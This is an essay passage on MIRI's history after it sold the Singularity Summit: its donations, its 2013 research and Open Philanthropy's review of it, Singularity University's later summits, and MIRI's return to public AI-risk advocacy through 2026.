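Much of the growth in donations came from one new donor, Jed McCaleb, who gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP in 2013. Without that gift, funding would have grown by 16% to 20%. Funding had been growing before the sale too, since 2012 was the institute's best fundraising year up to then. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, later reported that 263 donors had given $631,957 in MIRI's largest campaign so far.

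Thiel and his foundation gave the institute about $250,000 in 2013 and again in 2014, the same as Thiel gave in 2010–11. Karnofsky had suspected that Thiel supported the institute partly because of the Summit. If the Summit had been his main reason for giving, he would probably have given less after the institute sold it.

Some donors welcomed the change. About half of those who answered MIRI's survey mentioned being excited about its technical research. In the comments on a winter appeal from MIRI (2013), a donor who had just mailed a $10,000 cheque said they were "much happier" with the organisation than ever before. The donor praised the workshops and wanted more contact with academics.

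Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous 12 years combined. But seven of the ten reports that year were unusually short write-ups from a single workshop in December. He also thought that Yudkowsky had made far more progress on his own between 2000 and 2012 than all the 2013 workshops had, but hadn't published most of it. The increase therefore came partly from publishing a larger share of the research.

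MIRI was proudest of the result that began at the November 2012 workshop. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. Paul Christiano and the other participants partly got around this limit by having the language assign probabilities to its sentences instead of calling them true or false. Such a language can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. MIRI hoped the idea would help with an AI that rewrites its own code, because such an AI has to decide whether to trust its replacement's reasoning.

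Within hours of MIRI posting a draft in March 2013, several professional mathematicians had read it and commented, including Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A mathematician could enjoy a clearly stated problem without believing anything about AI risk. MIRI contrasted this response with that to its work on forecasting and strategy, which academics tended to ignore because it relied on assumptions they didn't share.

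The Summit had rarely earned this kind of attention. Peter Norvig and other experts had spoken there about their own work, whereas Gowers was responding to the institute's. But his commenting on a draft did not amount to endorsing MIRI's mission, and the workshop took place while the institute still owned the Summit. Muehlhauser also found that people who treated such problems as ordinary mathematics could work on them all day without producing anything useful for Friendly AI.

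MIRI grew from one researcher to four between the start of 2014 and March 2015. One of the new researchers, Nate Soares, had used MIRI's online list of recommended courses to improve his mathematics quickly enough to attend a workshop in 2013. He joined the staff in April 2014 and became executive director in 2015. The list probably helped him more than a conference would have, although it's unclear how he first heard of MIRI.

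These results can't be credited to the sale alone, because too much else changed. The rationality training had moved to a separate charity, and some donors had moved with it. MIRI had built its first complete donor database in 2012 and started a regular newsletter. Timelines notes that Muehlhauser received credit for making the organisation more professional and improving its reputation with donors. He began that work a year before the sale. By 2014, Bostrom's book and wider interest in AI were helping everyone in the field.

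In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose executive director was Karnofsky, assessed the new research more harshly. It asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's best recent work. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had been on stage at the 2012 Summit. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might do in one to three years without a supervisor.

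MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would react like this unless they had much more time to discuss the work. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy took both facts into account and gave MIRI $500,000, about a third of what it would have given per year to let MIRI grow as fast as possible.

Part of Open Philanthropy's reason for giving MIRI any money was MIRI's record before 2013. It thought MIRI had been one of the first to explain in detail how hard it would be to give an AI the right goals, and had inspired or helped other people doing useful work. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Open Philanthropy mentioned the Summit only as part of MIRI's history, and traced the early explanations to MIRI's writing, beginning in 2001.

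If Open Philanthropy was right, giving up the Summit sooner would have hurt the institute's publicity less than its defenders feared, but the institute would also have gained less from it. The usual complaint is that the Summit took time away from research, but an extra year or two of this research would have been worth fairly little by the reviewers' standards.

### What Singularity University did with the Summit

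Singularity University promised an expanded Summit designed around the subjects it already taught, including medicine, energy, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship as well as AI and robotics. It does not seem to have held another event in the old format under the Singularity Summit name. On its web page about the event, MIRI still calls the Summit an annual conference that it co-produces, but the list of talks there ends in 2012.

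The closest successor was Summit Europe, which Singularity University held at the Liszt Academy in Budapest in November 2013. Brad Templeton, who lectured at the university and had spoken at the 2009 Summit, described it as combining "the popular Singularity Summit series" with the university's own programme (*Robocars European Tour*, Brad Ideas, 2013). MIRI apparently did not count it as a Singularity Summit, since a few weeks later MIRI was still waiting for a date for the next one.

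Summit Europe had a different audience. Singularity University (2013) called it the first major programme of its kind for teaching executives to understand and use fast-growing technologies. The Liszt Academy (2013) also said the organisers had intended it for executives, who would learn to recognise great challenges and turn them into business opportunities.

Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University Summit Europe 2013* (2013) does not list AI risk in the institute's sense among the topics. The AI session was about robotic surgery, driverless cars, personal robots and their effects on industry. A session on security covered how criminals might use AI and robots, but the institute was concerned with the danger from machines that have their own goals. A speaker could still have raised that subject, but the organisers did not advertise it.

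Later events followed the same pattern. Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University Summit Europe 2014* (2014) advertised an audience of more than 900 executives, entrepreneurs and policymakers in Amsterdam, under the theme "Ignition: Embrace tomorrow by launching today". Tickets to a summit in Toronto cost up to $2,700, according to the University of Toronto's *SingularityU summit another example of Toronto's emerging innovation hub status*. That was more than four times the price of a ticket to the last Singularity Summit.

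This is some evidence that the institute had made a difference to the old programme, because the warning about AI risk seems to have disappeared after the institute left, even though Kurzweil was still involved. The loss was small, however, because little of that warning remained by 2012. Business leaders and policymakers were also an audience that MIRI would later try hard to reach.

### Why MIRI went back to the public

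MIRI kept research as its main focus for about a decade. In 2017 it began a new programme that involved more engineering, but by the end of 2020 Soares had concluded that the programme had "largely failed". In its later strategy, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The same document includes a short history of MIRI's changing priorities. It describes 2006 to 2012 as a time of trying to build communities and fields of study concerned with existential risk and better reasoning, and gives the rationality community as its example without mentioning the Summit. This is a fair description of what the institute achieved overall, but it makes those years sound more focused than they were. The 2012 Summit, for example, covered personal genomics, and people who came for that would not have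 thought the event was about existential risk.

MIRI returned to outreach because it had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public had reacted better than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* for shutting down advanced AI development, and the article was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. Later that year, the US Senate majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking those present how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

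This is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's conclusion in 2013 that inferential distance was too great for most newcomers. The most likely explanation is that the distance had shrunk. In 2006 the institute had to persuade its audience that a machine cleverer than people was possible at all, and robots and Kurzweil helped to do that. By 2023 anyone who had used ChatGPT could imagine such a machine without first reading years of blog posts.

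The new message had little in common with the Summit's. In May 2024, MIRI stated its objective as "Shut it Down" and named policymakers, their advisers and the general public as its audiences (MIRI, 2024). It rejected advice to be more diplomatic, arguing that plenty of groups already offered a softer version, that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would lead to measures strong enough to help.

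Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, added a dissenting note to the 2024 strategy. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A reader of the communications plan put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century below 20%, and complained that MIRI's case relied on analogies and made no predictions that anyone could test beforehand. Another reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if researchers seemed to make progress on safety in the next few years.

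The plan led to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2025. That December, MIRI launched its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). It raised $3,409,437 including matched donations, or about 56% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) still called this the best fundraising result in the organization's history.

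MIRI has not become much better at measuring what its outreach achieves. When MIRI (2025) posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply conceded that donors who wanted a specific, measurable result should give less. It described MIRI's work as a series of experiments, many of which would fail, with "the occasional home run". A defender of the Summit could have made the same argument in 2012, citing Chalmers's paper as the occasional success.

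By autumn 2026, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, as MIRI noted on its updates page. MIRI's campaign may have contributed, but a series of incidents involving AI systems and the speed of AI progress would have worried people anyway, so the effect of a bestselling book is at least as hard to isolate as that of a conference.

MIRI's return to public outreach shows that it never gave up on it for good. Its 2013 case against outreach depended on how little the public then understood and on who else was available to do the work, and both changed. The case against the Summit's mixed programme has held up better, because MIRI has chosen to deliver one message in its own words. But a blunt two-day conference on human extinction might have drawn very few people in 2006, so the success of MIRI's blunt message now is weak evidence that it would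 have worked then.

MIRI also no longer needs to organise its own events to reach a large or influential audience. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that Soares appeared with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner at a 2026 summit for chief executives run by the business channel CNBC.
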